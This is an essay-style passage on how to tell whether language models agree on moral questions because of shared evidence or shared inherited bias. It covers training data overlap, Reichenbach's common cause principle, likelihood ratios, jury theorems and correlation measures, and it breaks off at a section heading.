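# Experiments to separate shared moral evidence from inherited moral bias in language models

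## Why agreement among models trained on human text is hard to interpret

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn to write from an enormous quantity of text, most of it by human authors. When people ask them moral questions, models from rival companies often give the same answer. They may agree because the text contains good evidence about the question, or because it contains a widespread prejudice that they have all learned. The answers look alike in both cases, so finding out which explanation is right requires experiments on the training itself.

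In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) put 500 short moral questions to seven models and five human annotators, with three annotators answering each question. In one question, a driver explains that he need not pay cash at the toll booth because he stole the car. All seven models rejected the excuse and gave "morally wrong" as the main reason. The human annotators also rejected it, but two of the three marked it as irrelevant, since stealing a car has no bearing on how one pays a toll.

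Seven models condemn the theft, but these may not be seven independent opinions. Five of the models trace back to Google: Gemini, two sizes of Gemma, and two Slovene-centred models that a Ljubljana team built on Gemma. The other two, Claude and ChatGPT, bring the number of companies to three. Across all the questions, pairs of models drawn from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT gave the same verdict about 91% of the time on average, while the human annotators matched one another about 88% of the time.

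The three leading models agreed less on reasons than on verdicts. They were still more alike in their reasons than the humans were, and on some kinds of question by a much wider margin. On everyday cases of wrongdoing, annotators could tick several principles, such as harm, promise-keeping or respect. The overlap between two annotators is the number of principles both ticked, divided by the number at least one ticked. It averaged 0.69 among the three leading models, 0.42 among the humans, and 0.35 between humans and models. The five humans shared a broadly Central European background, yet their reasons varied more than those of models from three different companies. This is weak evidence for treating the models' agreement as "one opinion". A model may simply apply a list of categories more evenly than a person does, and Machidon and colleagues caution that the reasons a model states need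 not be the ones that produced its answer.

Sometimes the models agree with each other but disagree with human annotators. In one example, all the annotators thought that a man who had sold a customer a nice truck could reasonably expect the customer to recommend him. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and both Gemma models called the expectation unreasonable.

The agreement can extend well beyond stolen cars. *The AIs seem like EAs* (2026) describes an informal test in which ten configurations of seven models answered one question about giving money and another about the morally best jobs. The answers leaned strongly towards effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. On jobs, the models usually hedged until the prompt told them to pick an answer. Few people hold those views as a package, so average human opinion is a poor explanation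 for the agreement. The models may have absorbed good arguments, or people in the movement may have written a great deal of the training text.

Models also disagree on moral questions, and any explanation of their agreement has to account for this. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) found that models weigh basic moral concerns differently from one another and from a representative human sample, and that the differences grow as models become more capable. In an older and very informal trial, *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey*, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 all chose the view that there are objective moral truths. But on eating animals, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o chose veganism, Claude chose vegetarianism, and Gemini chose omnivorism.

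### How models come to share sources

Companies make a model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict a large body of text. Software cuts each document into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every position the model assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The training procedure then computes a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 when *p* is 0.5 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. The procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower this penalty over trillions of tokens. The penalty doesn't directly depend on whether the text is true, so a false sentence gets the same penalty as a true one that is equally hard to predict. To predict old newspapers well, a model also has to predict their prejudices well.

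A model that has been pretrained but not trained further is called a base model. It continues whatever text it receives, whether that is the opening of a Victorian sermon or of a human-rights report, so its answer to a moral question depends heavily on how the prompt begins.

Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant and shapes what it will say. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists instruction data, reinforcement learning data and human-preference data. Instruction data are sample requests with suitable replies. Preference data record which of several replies a judge preferred, and reinforcement learning makes replies of the preferred kind more likely. Some companies also write down their standards. In an archived notice, Anthropic described a "constitution" for Claude, a set of principles that guides its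 training and draws in part on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Two companies that drew on the same Declaration, or hired raters with similar outlooks, could produce assistants that agree even if their pretraining had nothing in common.

In practice, different models' pretraining data overlaps a good deal. The usual starting point is Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the web. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), it holds over 300 billion pages and adds three to five billion a month, with Blogspot, Wikipedia and eBay among the most frequent sites. It leaves out pages behind a login, which excludes much of social media. Common Crawl says that more than 80% of the training tokens for OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, came from its archive. More recently, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary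 of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 both list Common Crawl as a source of text.

Developers filter Common Crawl in different ways, but the resulting collections are only partly separate. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) measured the overlap between public training collections prepared by different teams. FineWeb-2 and HPLT 2.0, both filtered from Common Crawl, shared 9.19 billion tokens of Turkish. C4 and CulturaX, also derived from Common Crawl, shared 9.16 billion tokens of Arabic. Separate text does exist, since a collection drawn from PDF documents shared almost nothing with the other Arabic sources.

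Models are also trained on text that other models wrote. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's training included synthetic text from earlier GPT models and from specialised internal and third-party models, some of it on safety. The company's own web crawl, which ran until about May 2026, has almost certainly picked up pages written by chatbots. Some of the similarity between models may also come from how they are built and trained more than from the text itself. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) attributes the sameness of model output partly to shared architecture, the common goal of predicting the next token, and overlapping fine-tuning, which together may push different models towards the same few likely responses.

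All of these are common sources, meaning things that shaped both of the models that agree. An outsider cannot work out how much any two commercial models share. The EU's AI Act obliges companies to publish summaries of their training content, and the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin has been grading these summaries. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that most providers name Common Crawl without stating which version they used, and that none lists the specific websites it crawled. The lab's running table, *GPAI Training Transparency*, gives the summaries for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 a D+ for usefulness.

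Open projects disclose much more about their training data. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) lists the OLMo models, whose developers also released the Dolma corpus, among the few for which everything is published. But open models can still share sources. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists the datasets behind its Apertus 1.5 models, and two of the main ones, FineWeb-2 and Nemotron-CC, are also filtered Common Crawl. Researchers who want two models with separate sources will probably have to train them themselves.

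### A report and an editorial

Shared training text is a concern because not all of it is good evidence. In a hypothetical provincial newspaper from the 1840s, a reporter describes a flogging at the barracks. The soldier received 150 lashes with a surgeon standing by, lost consciousness before the end, and still had open wounds on his back three weeks later. On the facing page, the editor writes that the man deserved every stroke. A model trained on this newspaper would be trained on both the report and the editor's opinion.

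The report of the flogging is moral evidence, meaning information in text that supports a moral conclusion, such as facts about harm, reports of experience, and arguments. It could give a reader who had never thought about flogging a reason to oppose it. The editor's sentence that such men deserve the lash gives no reason. An inherited moral bias is a moral verdict that a model repeats because its sources held it, whether or not anything supports it. A model would show this bias if it repeated the editor's verdict for that reason.

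On this definition, a bias can be correct. A modern columnist who calls flogging barbaric without giving a reason passes on a bare verdict, just as the old editor did, and most readers today would agree with the columnist. The two pages also don't divide neatly into evidence and bias. The editor might add that flogging keeps the other soldiers in order, which is an argument that records of desertion could support or undermine. The reporter also chose what to report, and a newspaper that described the wounds of soldiers but never those of slaves would skew the evidence even if its facts were true.

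If several models condemn flogging, they may be drawing on thousands of accounts of what it does to people, or on generations of later writers who took its wrongness for granted. The verdict is the same either way. Asking for reasons is of limited help, because a model can learn the stock justification from the same text as the verdict.

### Why realists and anti-realists both have a stake

The value of this agreement as evidence would depend partly on what morality is. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. *Debate*, a defence of realism on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares such truths to the fact that its author has arms, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Anti-realists deny that such moral truths exist. Many think moral judgements express attitudes, or are true only relative to a person or a culture.

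For a moral realist, agreement matters because it may be a sign of truth, like matching measurements from separate laboratories. But if the laboratories all used the same faulty thermometer, their matching measurements are little evidence of the true temperature.

Anti-realists, who deny that there are moral truths independent of human attitudes, still have reason to ask why models agree. If assistants used all over the world agree because they all learned from one culture's writing, their agreement is evidence of only that culture's attitudes. If models that learned from quite different cultures agreed, that would show an overlap in human attitudes, which would be useful to anyone deciding how a widely used assistant should behave. Anti-realists can also still distinguish moral evidence from inherited bias, because they can care whether an attitude is informed. For example, many people who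 approve of flogging in the abstract might stop approving if they read a reporter's account of a flogging.

### Would agreement among AI philosophers be evidence?

The blogger Hazem Hasan states the realist hope most directly in *Awesome Evidence for Morality*. He argues that people who are certain objective morality does not exist must hold that no possible observation could count in its favour, so a single counterexample defeats their certainty. One of his counterexamples is fanciful, a distant galaxy whose stars spell out that Kant was right. Another is something engineers might actually produce, AI "super-philosophers", "built a few different ways", that reach the same ethics. Hasan would count it as some evidence even if they agreed only that utilitarianism is false.

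Hasan argues that the convergence is more probable if moral facts exist than if they don't, so seeing it should raise one's confidence that they exist. He cautions that "Convergence isn't proof" and considers the objection that the minds might agree because of shared human data, a shared evolutionary past, or the usefulness of cooperation to almost any goal. He replies that there is still some chance that very different minds would agree for a better reason than shared bias. That seems right, but if a common source would have made the models agree anyway, the probability of convergence is close to 1 whether or not moral facts exist, and seeing it should hardly change anyone's confidence that they do.

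The strength of agreement as evidence therefore depends on how much the minds differ, and in what respect. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Hasan builds on an essay by the pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who suggests training several AIs and trusting them where they converge. The essay also describes a plan by the researcher Carl Shulman, in which the AIs would follow different rules of reasoning, some leaning more on intuition and others more on simplicity. Developers would find out which rules do best on questions with checkable answers, then use the AIs that follow those rules to answer the uncheckable ones. These AIs would differ in method, but nothing in the plan requires them to have different training data. Bentham's Bulldog even counts shared human data as an advantage, because AIs trained on it will probably pick up human intuitions, and current models already agree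 that pointless intense pain is bad. But if AIs do pick up human intuitions this way, their agreement about pain partly repeats the human view in their training data. Bentham's Bulldog also concedes that reflection may only make beliefs more consistent without correcting a wrong starting point.

A commenter under Hasan's post objected that anyone who can design minds can design them to hold any ethical view, so agreement among designed minds may show only what the designers wanted. Hasan answered that being able to force a view on a mind does not mean anyone has to, and that builders could try to keep their own influence out. The commenter doubted that any set-up could avoid building in the answer. According to another comment, if a super-philosopher did discover something about ethics, the evidence would be its argument, and counting the AIs that agreed would add nothing.

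The designed-minds objection already has some force for today's assistants, because post-training is a way of designing what a model will say. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* reports on a test of 100 ethical dilemmas in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 complied with only 24% of the requests that would break a moral rule, while xAI's Grok 4.2 carried out requests that other models refused. Companies that can make their models differ this much can presumably also make them agree, on purpose or by copying one another's habits. Because post-training could produce either result, disagreement among assistants is no easier to interpret than agreement.

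But the objection is strongest when the builder chooses the moral view. A builder can instead choose sources by a rule that ignores their moral content, such as publication date, and see which view results. Four kinds of experiment take this or a related approach. Researchers can train models on disjoint corpora, which share no documents, and check whether the models still agree. They can train a time-locked model from scratch on text from before a set date, so that later opinions cannot influence it. They can use training-data attribution to estimate which documents caused a given answer, then read those documents to see whether they contain reports and arguments or only verdicts. They can also use ablation, which means removing one part of training, such as the moral text or a stage of post-training, and measuring how the answers change.

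## What shared evidence and shared bias each predict

Suppose two models both answer that flogging soldiers is wrong. Drawing a causal diagram, with an arrow from each cause to its effects, is one way to work out what could have made them agree.

The diagram starts with facts about flogging, such as the wounds it left and whether it kept other soldiers in order. If the moral question has a correct answer, these facts help determine it, so an arrow runs from them to that answer. Another arrow runs from the facts to the reports and arguments that people wrote about flogging. Arrows then run from these texts to both models, which learned from them in pretraining.

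The diagram doesn't need an arrow from the correct answer to the models. The models could be right even if the correctness of the answer had no effect on them, as happens in some ordinary cases. *Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann 2013) describes a homicide trial in which the jurors learn that the defendant bought cyanide. The purchase made the poisoning easier and also made the jurors suspicious, so their opinions can track the defendant's guilt even though the guilt did not cause them. Similarly, the wounds from flogging may both make it wrong and lead people to write against it. An anti-realist can remove the correct answer from the diagram and keep the rest.

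Human text also contains verdicts on flogging. Some of the people who wrote them had seen a flogging or read about one, so an arrow runs from the facts and reports to the verdicts. Others took their opinions from their class, church or regiment and would have held them whatever flogging did to people, so a separate arrow runs from these attitudes to the verdicts. The verdicts reach both models through pretraining. Post-training adds the last arrows, since similar company standards can also make models agree.

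The main routes to the two answers are therefore:

- facts about flogging → reports and arguments in text → both models' answers
- attitudes of past writers → verdicts in text → both models' answers
- similar company standards → post-training → both models' answers

Language models acquire moral evidence through reports and inherit moral bias through verdicts. Post-training can pass on either, because a company's standards may rest on good reasons or on the habits of the people who wrote them.

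### Why both explanations fit the same agreement

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed a principle for cases like this in a book that came out in 1956, after his death. Suppose two events happen together more often than they would by chance. Then either one of them causes the other, or some earlier event causes both. If A and B are the two events and C is their common cause, then

P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) P(B | C)

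The vertical bar means "given that". If C has happened, the probability that A and B both happen is the product of their separate probabilities given C, so learning whether A happened doesn't change the probability of B. The same is true if C has not happened. Reichenbach described this by saying that C "screens off" A from B.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) works through Reichenbach's example of a travelling theatre troupe. The leading man and leading lady usually eat together, and on 10% of nights the restaurant's food is bad. Each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 after bad food and 0.1 otherwise, so each is ill on 17% of nights overall. If their illnesses were independent, both would be ill on 2.9% of nights (0.17 × 0.17), but both are ill on 7.3%. The bad food accounts for the whole correlation, since on nights with bad food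 the probability that both are ill is 0.64, the same as if the illnesses were independent (0.8 × 0.8).

Now suppose the food was always fine, and the illness came from a cold that went round the troupe, with the same probabilities. Both actors would again be ill on 7.3% of nights. Someone who counted only the nights of illness could infer that the actors shared something, but not whether it was a meal or a cold.

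Measured correlations between models can likewise establish that the models share something, but not that they share evidence. Suppose two models answer a set of yes-or-no moral questions, and their shared text leans towards "yes" on half of them and "no" on the other half. Each model independently follows the text with probability 0.9. They agree when both follow it (0.81) or both depart from it (0.01), so they agree 82% of the time, compared with 50% for two models with unrelated text. These figures are the same whether the text leans one way because of surgeons' reports or because of editorials.

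Other common causes may also remain after a researcher accounts for one. In another of Dietrich and Spiekermann's examples, sunny weather makes every juror more lenient, so the jurors' opinions are correlated even across cases where the defendant is innocent. Similarly, two models with no pretraining text in common could still agree because of post-training. And according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle*, something can meet all of Reichenbach's conditions without being a common cause. So even if a researcher found that some feature of the text screened off one model's answers from another's, they would not know that this feature had made the models agree.

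### What ten agreeing models are worth

How much this matters depends on how much evidence the models' agreement would provide if they were independent. A likelihood ratio measures the strength of that evidence. It is the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

Suppose a body of text gives the right answer to yes-or-no moral questions 60% of the time, whichever answer is right. If the text condemns flogging, the likelihood ratio in favour of flogging being wrong is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Someone who started undecided should now be 60% confident that it is wrong.

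Suppose that ten models only repeat this text. They all condemn flogging whenever the text does, so the likelihood ratio for their ten answers is still 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If ten independent sources, each right 60% of the time, all condemned flogging, the ratio would instead be 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58, and the undecided person should become about 98% confident.

Sources are independent here if, once the correct answer is known, one source's verdict gives no further information about another's. Independent sources can still agree more often than coin tosses do, because accurate sources are often both right.

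In practice, nobody knows whether ten models are copies or independent. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are fully independent and a 10% chance that all ten repeat one source. One might expect the ratio to be a little below 58, but it is

(0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.6¹⁰) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.4¹⁰) ≈ 1.6

This is barely better than one source, because ten independent sources of this quality would almost never all agree. They would all give the right answer only about 0.6% of the time, whereas ten copies always agree. Unanimity is therefore a sign of copying. Even if the chance of copying were only 1%, the ratio would be about 2.9.

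More accurate sources raise the ratio considerably. If each source were right 90% of the time and the chance of copying were 10%, the ratio would be about 40, compared with 9 for a single source. But it is hard to say how accurate any source is on moral questions, and the text is unlikely to be 90% reliable in the cases where people most want help from models.

### Whether a dependent witness can add anything

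Many philosophers accept that ten copies count as one, though some reject it. In *Experts* (2001), Goldman asks how a novice should choose between experts who disagree, and whether it matters that one has more supporters. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, because they hold the same beliefs, but someone who already knows the guru's opinion learns nothing from the followers' opinions.

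Goldman proves this with likelihood ratios. Let X and Y be two people who both believe a hypothesis H. The ratio for their joint belief is the ratio for X's belief alone, multiplied by

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

Y's agreement supports X's opinion only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. A blind follower agrees in both cases, so its opinion adds no evidence. The same is true if Y follows X 80% or 40% of the time, as long as the rate is the same whether X is right or wrong.

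Goldman describes two ways this could happen. Y might have separate access to the facts, as a second eyewitness does. Or Y might listen to X's reasons, think of objections X missed, and agree only after finding answers to them. Training language models on separate text is an attempt to give them separate access. Even if two models share all their text, one can still check the other's reasons if it can catch bad arguments that the other would repeat.

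In *When experts disagree*, Coady argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general, and that the formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. Jennifer Lackey, in a 2013 paper, also argued that dependent beliefs can add weight. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* (2019) sets out Lackey's argument using a logic exam in which Chad copies Beth's answer, while Anna gives a different one. Lackey thinks Chad's agreement should count for something if he checks Beth's answer before copying it, or at least considers whether she is reliable. If he copies her blindly, his agreement counts for nothing, because he is being irrational and so is no longer Beth's equal as a judge of the question. On this view, no special rule about dependence is needed.

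Barnett replies with a case in which nobody is irrational. Millions of people tell the sex of a chicken from the way it struts, and one person, Dawn, tells it from the way it moves its head. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. If the millions say that a chicken is male and Dawn says it is female, an onlooker should consider the two answers equally likely, even if the millions discovered their method separately and have never met. Their opinions count as one because anyone who knew the method could predict all their answers from one person's.

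Barnett accepts that Chad's good opinion of Beth is evidence for her answer. But that opinion would be just as strong as evidence if Chad fell ill and missed the exam, so his copied answer adds nothing to it. This narrows the disagreement with Lackey. Both give weight to checking, but they differ on whether a copied belief adds any weight once the onlooker has counted the checking behind it.

For experiments on models, Barnett's account seems more useful because it focuses on whether the second model could have given a different answer. The chicken example also shows why separate text may not be enough. Two models with no documents in common could still count as one source of evidence if their shared architecture and training method would have led them to the same answer anyway.

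The possibility of disagreement isn't enough to make a second opinion informative either. In another of Barnett's cases, Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless he gets a six, in which case he writes the opposite. He sometimes disagrees with her, and he is right more often than not if she is accurate, but his answer adds nothing for anyone who has seen hers. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so occasional disagreement between two of them could be similarly uninformative.

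Pairs of models probably fall somewhere between copying and full independence. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, illustrate Lackey's idea of partial dependence with two experts who base a belief on the same new book. Each expert also judges the book by what they already know, so two endorsements are stronger evidence than one. Two models trained on the same reports of flogging could be like these experts if each had enough background knowledge to identify implausible reports. But a model's background knowledge also comes from its training text, and if both models got it from the same source, they would tend to miss the same false reports.

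### When the shared evidence is misleading

Shared evidence can mislead, just as shared bias can. Jury theorems, which are mathematical results about how often groups reach the right decision, make this precise. The first, from the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785, shows that if jurors are independent and each is right more than half the time, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows.

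Real jurors hear the same witnesses, so they are not independent. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's example, doctors rely on a pregnancy test that has given a false negative, and asking more doctors to look at the result won't help. Their model therefore divides problems into easy ones, on which each juror is right with some probability *p* above one half, and hard ones, on which each is right with probability 1 − *p*. Given the evidence and other common causes, the jurors judge independently. As the jury grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches the share of problems that are easy.

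Suppose that 60% of problems are easy, and that a juror is right with probability *p* = 0.9 on easy problems and 0.1 on the rest. A single juror is then right 58% of the time (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1), and a jury of unlimited size is right 60% of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* says that a group "cannot beat the facts". This result requires a correct answer that the vote doesn't create, but it doesn't require moral realism. It also holds if a society constructs its moral facts, as long as it has done so before the vote.

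Models could therefore agree entirely because of the evidence and still be wrong. If nearly all surviving accounts of flogging came from officers who never visited the hospital, models that weighed those accounts carefully might agree that flogging did little harm. This would be a reasonable mistake, and they could make it without repeating anyone's verdict.

Correlated witnesses are not always less reliable than independent ones. *The Value of Independence between Experts* (Wright, 2024) criticises Finnur Dellsén's proof that agreement among more autonomous experts is more likely to be correct. The proof compares two groups whose members are individually just as likely to accept a hypothesis, but one group's opinions are more correlated, so its members all accept it together more often. It assumes that both groups are equally likely to reach this agreement when the hypothesis is true, so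 all the extra agreement in the correlated group must be on falsehoods. Wright points out that if the groups were instead equally likely to agree on falsehoods, the extra agreement would all be on truths, and the correlated group would be more reliable.

Some kinds of dependence make agreement stronger evidence. Barnett imagines two students who are each right five times out of six but never make a mistake on the same question, so whenever they agree, they must be right. A weaker form of this effect could occur with training text. If officers' letters tended to excuse flogging and soldiers' letters tended to exaggerate it, a conclusion that models drew from both sets would have stronger evidence behind it than one drawn from two sets with unrelated faults.

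Wright's point applies to evidence and bias. Good shared evidence should make models agree more often on true answers, while a mistaken shared prejudice should make them agree more often on false ones. Researchers could count both kinds of agreement if they had a list of correct moral answers. Without such a list, they have to change what the models learn from.

### What removing a source can show

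Suppose researchers remove every newspaper from the pretraining text of two models, retrain them, and ask about flogging. If both models still condemn it, they did not inherit this view from newspapers alone. But this result doesn't show whether the view came from good evidence or prejudice, because the models could have learned it from novels and sermons that contained either good evidence or the same prejudice as the newspapers.

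Researchers would also have to check which answer the models gave, because two models that both switched to approving of flogging would still agree with each other, but no longer on their original answer. They would need to ask more than one question, since two models guessing at random would agree on a single yes-or-no question half the time, but on all of ten such questions only about once in a thousand trials.

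If models trained without the newspapers stop agreeing about flogging, that does little on its own to show whether the newspapers supplied evidence or bias, because agreement should collapse in either case. The newspapers contained reports as well as editorials, and someone who knew about the wounds only from those reports would have had no reason to oppose flogging without them. Similarly, if a country's only weather station closed, its forecasters might start to disagree even if the station's readings had been accurate.

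If the agreement survives when a source is removed, that source was not its only cause. A collapse shows that the source mattered, but not what in it mattered.

To separate shared evidence from shared bias, researchers need to change the verdicts in the training data while holding the supporting facts fixed, or the reverse. For example, they could delete every verdict on flogging, including the editor's opinion that the soldier deserved every stroke, but keep the reports of what happened to soldiers. Models that relied on evidence should still give the same answers, while agreement among models that only inherited verdicts should weaken. Deleting the reports and keeping the verdicts should have the opposite effects. An ablation that varies both facts and verdicts can test these predictions together.

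Reversing the verdicts would be a clearer test than deleting them. Researchers could rewrite each condemnation of flogging as an approval and leave the factual reports unchanged. A model that inherits verdicts should then approve of flogging, while a model that relies on the reports should still condemn it. The rewriting would be difficult because facts and verdicts are often in the same sentence. A reporter who calls a flogging "savage", for example, both describes and condemns it.

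Reversal would also help if either the reports or the verdicts alone would be enough to make the models condemn flogging. Deleting either one would then change nothing, and researchers might wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Reversing one would make the two point in opposite directions, so the models' judgments could not agree with both.

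## Measuring moral agreement without an answer key

Shared mistakes are easiest to study on questions with known answers. If two models choose the same wrong option in an exam, they can't be agreeing because the answer is true, so they probably have something else in common. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted such cases in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two public leaderboards, which record how models score on standard tests. One, run by the company Hugging Face, had answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. The other, Stanford's Helm, had answers from 71 models to 14,042.

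Each Helm question has three wrong options, so two models that both err would match a third of the time if they chose among those options at random. They actually matched 60% of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, so the chance rate is about 13%, but pairs of models matched 42% of the time. Models with the same developer or the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their developers and architectures differed. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this last result, since accurate models that gave the same correct answer would both be marked wrong.

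Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converted shared errors into an effective number of witnesses, meaning the number of independent models that would carry as much information as a correlated group. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators served as the answer key. Kohli recorded a 1 for each error and a 0 for each correct answer, then calculated how strongly each pair of records was correlated. If *r* is the average of these correlations and *k* is the number of models, the effective number is

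n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) r)

The statistician Leslie Kish developed this formula for surveys whose respondents resemble one another. If each vote has variance *v*, the average of *k* correlated votes has variance *v*(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*, while the average of *n* independent votes has variance *v*/*n*. Setting the two equal and solving for *n* gives the formula.

On RewardBench, a test in which the models choose the better of two chatbot replies, the average correlation was 0.44. The nine judges therefore counted as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.44), or about two, independent judges. On the main sentence task, the correlation was 0.39 and *n_eff* was 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation barely helps, because *n_eff* cannot exceed 1/*r*, which is about 2.3 when *r* is 0.44.

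All nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 sentence pairs, and they were wrong on 9% of those. Two independent judges would be wrong about 10% of the time when they agreed, if each was right 68% of the time, roughly the average here, and their errors fell evenly on the two wrong answers. Using models from different companies did not make the judges independent, since the most correlated pair was Claude and Gemini.

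The figures differ somewhat for other groups of models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, and estimated that a group of sixteen was equivalent to 4.7. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), 32 judges counted as only about two when scored against a single correct answer.

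### Why the count needs an answer key

Using Kish's formula this way requires a record of each model's errors, but on a disputed moral question nobody can say which shared answers are errors.

Without an answer key, researchers can still measure how correlated the models' answers are. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) did this for five models that judged whether software packages were relevant to cryptography. The number of "yes" votes varied about three times as much from package to package as it would have if the models had voted independently. The researchers concluded that the five models were equivalent to about 1.6 independent evaluations.

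The calculation needs no answer key, but it can make accurate models look dependent on one another. Ten perfectly accurate models would give identical answers, so they would count as one independent source even if they had no training documents in common.

Another option is to use human opinion as the answer key. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers that tested the moral competence of language models, and 75% compared the models' judgments with a reference such as crowd or expert opinion. They object that reasonable people disagree about many moral questions, so there is often no single correct answer. Human opinion may also contain the bias that researchers are looking for. If army officers in the 1840s had written the key, a model that repeated their approval of flogging would have scored as correct. Asking a hundred readers is a good way to find out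 what an English sentence implies, but a less reliable way to find out whether flogging is wrong.

### Agreement beyond chance

Researchers can still ask whether two models agree more often than their separate answer rates would produce by chance. Suppose each model condemns 90% of the cases it sees. If their answers were otherwise unrelated, both would condemn 81% of cases (0.9 × 0.9) and both would excuse 1% (0.1 × 0.1), so they would agree 82% of the time. If they actually agree 90% of the time, their excess agreement is only eight percentage points. Cohen's kappa expresses this excess as a share of the largest excess possible:

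κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

In the study by Machidon and colleagues, the leading models still agreed with each other more than the human annotators did after this kind of correction. A version of kappa for groups was 0.82 for Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, and 0.76 for the humans.

Kappa is hard to interpret when nearly all the answers are the same. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), two raters checked whether edits to 100 dilemmas had changed the intended feature. One said yes every time and the other said yes 98 times. They agreed on 98% of cases, but two raters answering independently at those rates would be expected to agree just as often, so kappa was zero. A list of atrocities that every model condemns would have the same problem, so a useful test also needs cases that models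 excuse.

Chance agreement is also hard to define. The simple calculation assumes that a model is equally likely to condemn every case, but almost any reader will condemn a murder more readily than a white lie. Two models could therefore agree more often than the calculated chance rate just because both condemn the obviously worse cases more often.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, found a similar problem with exam questions. When they reanalysed leaderboard data of the kind Kim and colleagues had used, but allowed some questions to be harder than others, much of the excess correlation disappeared and some became slightly negative. They also proved that a flexible enough account of the questions can explain away any pattern of agreement.

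The measured correlation also depended on which models were included. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, they found little correlation, because the questions that all these models failed seemed to be hard questions. The correlation appeared as they added models from other companies, some of which could answer those questions.

In ethics, the counterpart of an easy question is a blatantly wrong act. But if every model has absorbed the same prejudice, a harmless act could look blatantly wrong in the data, and adjusting for "blatant" cases would hide the prejudice. Comparing training conditions is more informative than any single figure for excess agreement. Researchers can keep the questions and the definition of chance fixed, then check whether models trained on separate text show less excess agreement than models trained on the same text. Jo and colleagues recommend choosing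 the baseline on theoretical grounds and repeating the analysis with other reasonable baselines.

### Agreement beyond human opinion

Two models may agree simply because both reflect what most people think. To test for this, researchers can subtract the human answer from each model's answer and see whether the remainders, called residuals, are still correlated. Kim and colleagues did this for 20 models that rated how well résumés matched job descriptions. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between residuals was about 0.65.

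A moral version could use the approach in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), which compares the share of people who find an action acceptable with the share of a model's repeated answers that call it acceptable. Suppose 70% of people accept a certain white lie, while one model accepts it in 95% of its answers and another in 92%. The residuals, or differences from the human share, are 25 and 22 percentage points. If the two models differ from human opinion in the same direction on many dilemmas, they probably share something that average opinion doesn't explain.

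In the data from Machidon and colleagues, Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT each matched the human majority on 88% to 89% of questions. By a rough calculation, any two of them would agree about 80% of the time if the human majority were the only thing connecting them. They agreed about 91% of the time.

But those majorities came from only three annotators per question. Where the annotators split two to one, a larger group might have sided with the minority. Two models that both matched the larger group's opinion would then both disagree with the recorded majority. Larger panels would reduce this problem and let researchers use the whole spread of human answers, as *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* did for sentence judgments. By that measure, the 32 judges were worth between 2.3 and 3.75 humans.

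Researchers can also compute residuals from a model's own simpler judgments, without human answers. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) had ten models score 160 combinations of acts. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.94, much of which came from agreement about the individual acts. The paper then subtracted the scores predicted from each model's ratings of the separate acts. The remainders still had a correlation of 0.57, so the models also agreed about how acts combine.

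Subtracting human opinion cannot separate moral evidence from inherited bias, because human opinion reflects both. The method is better suited to finding a narrower common source, such as similar company standards or a large amount of text from one movement.

### Control items of two kinds

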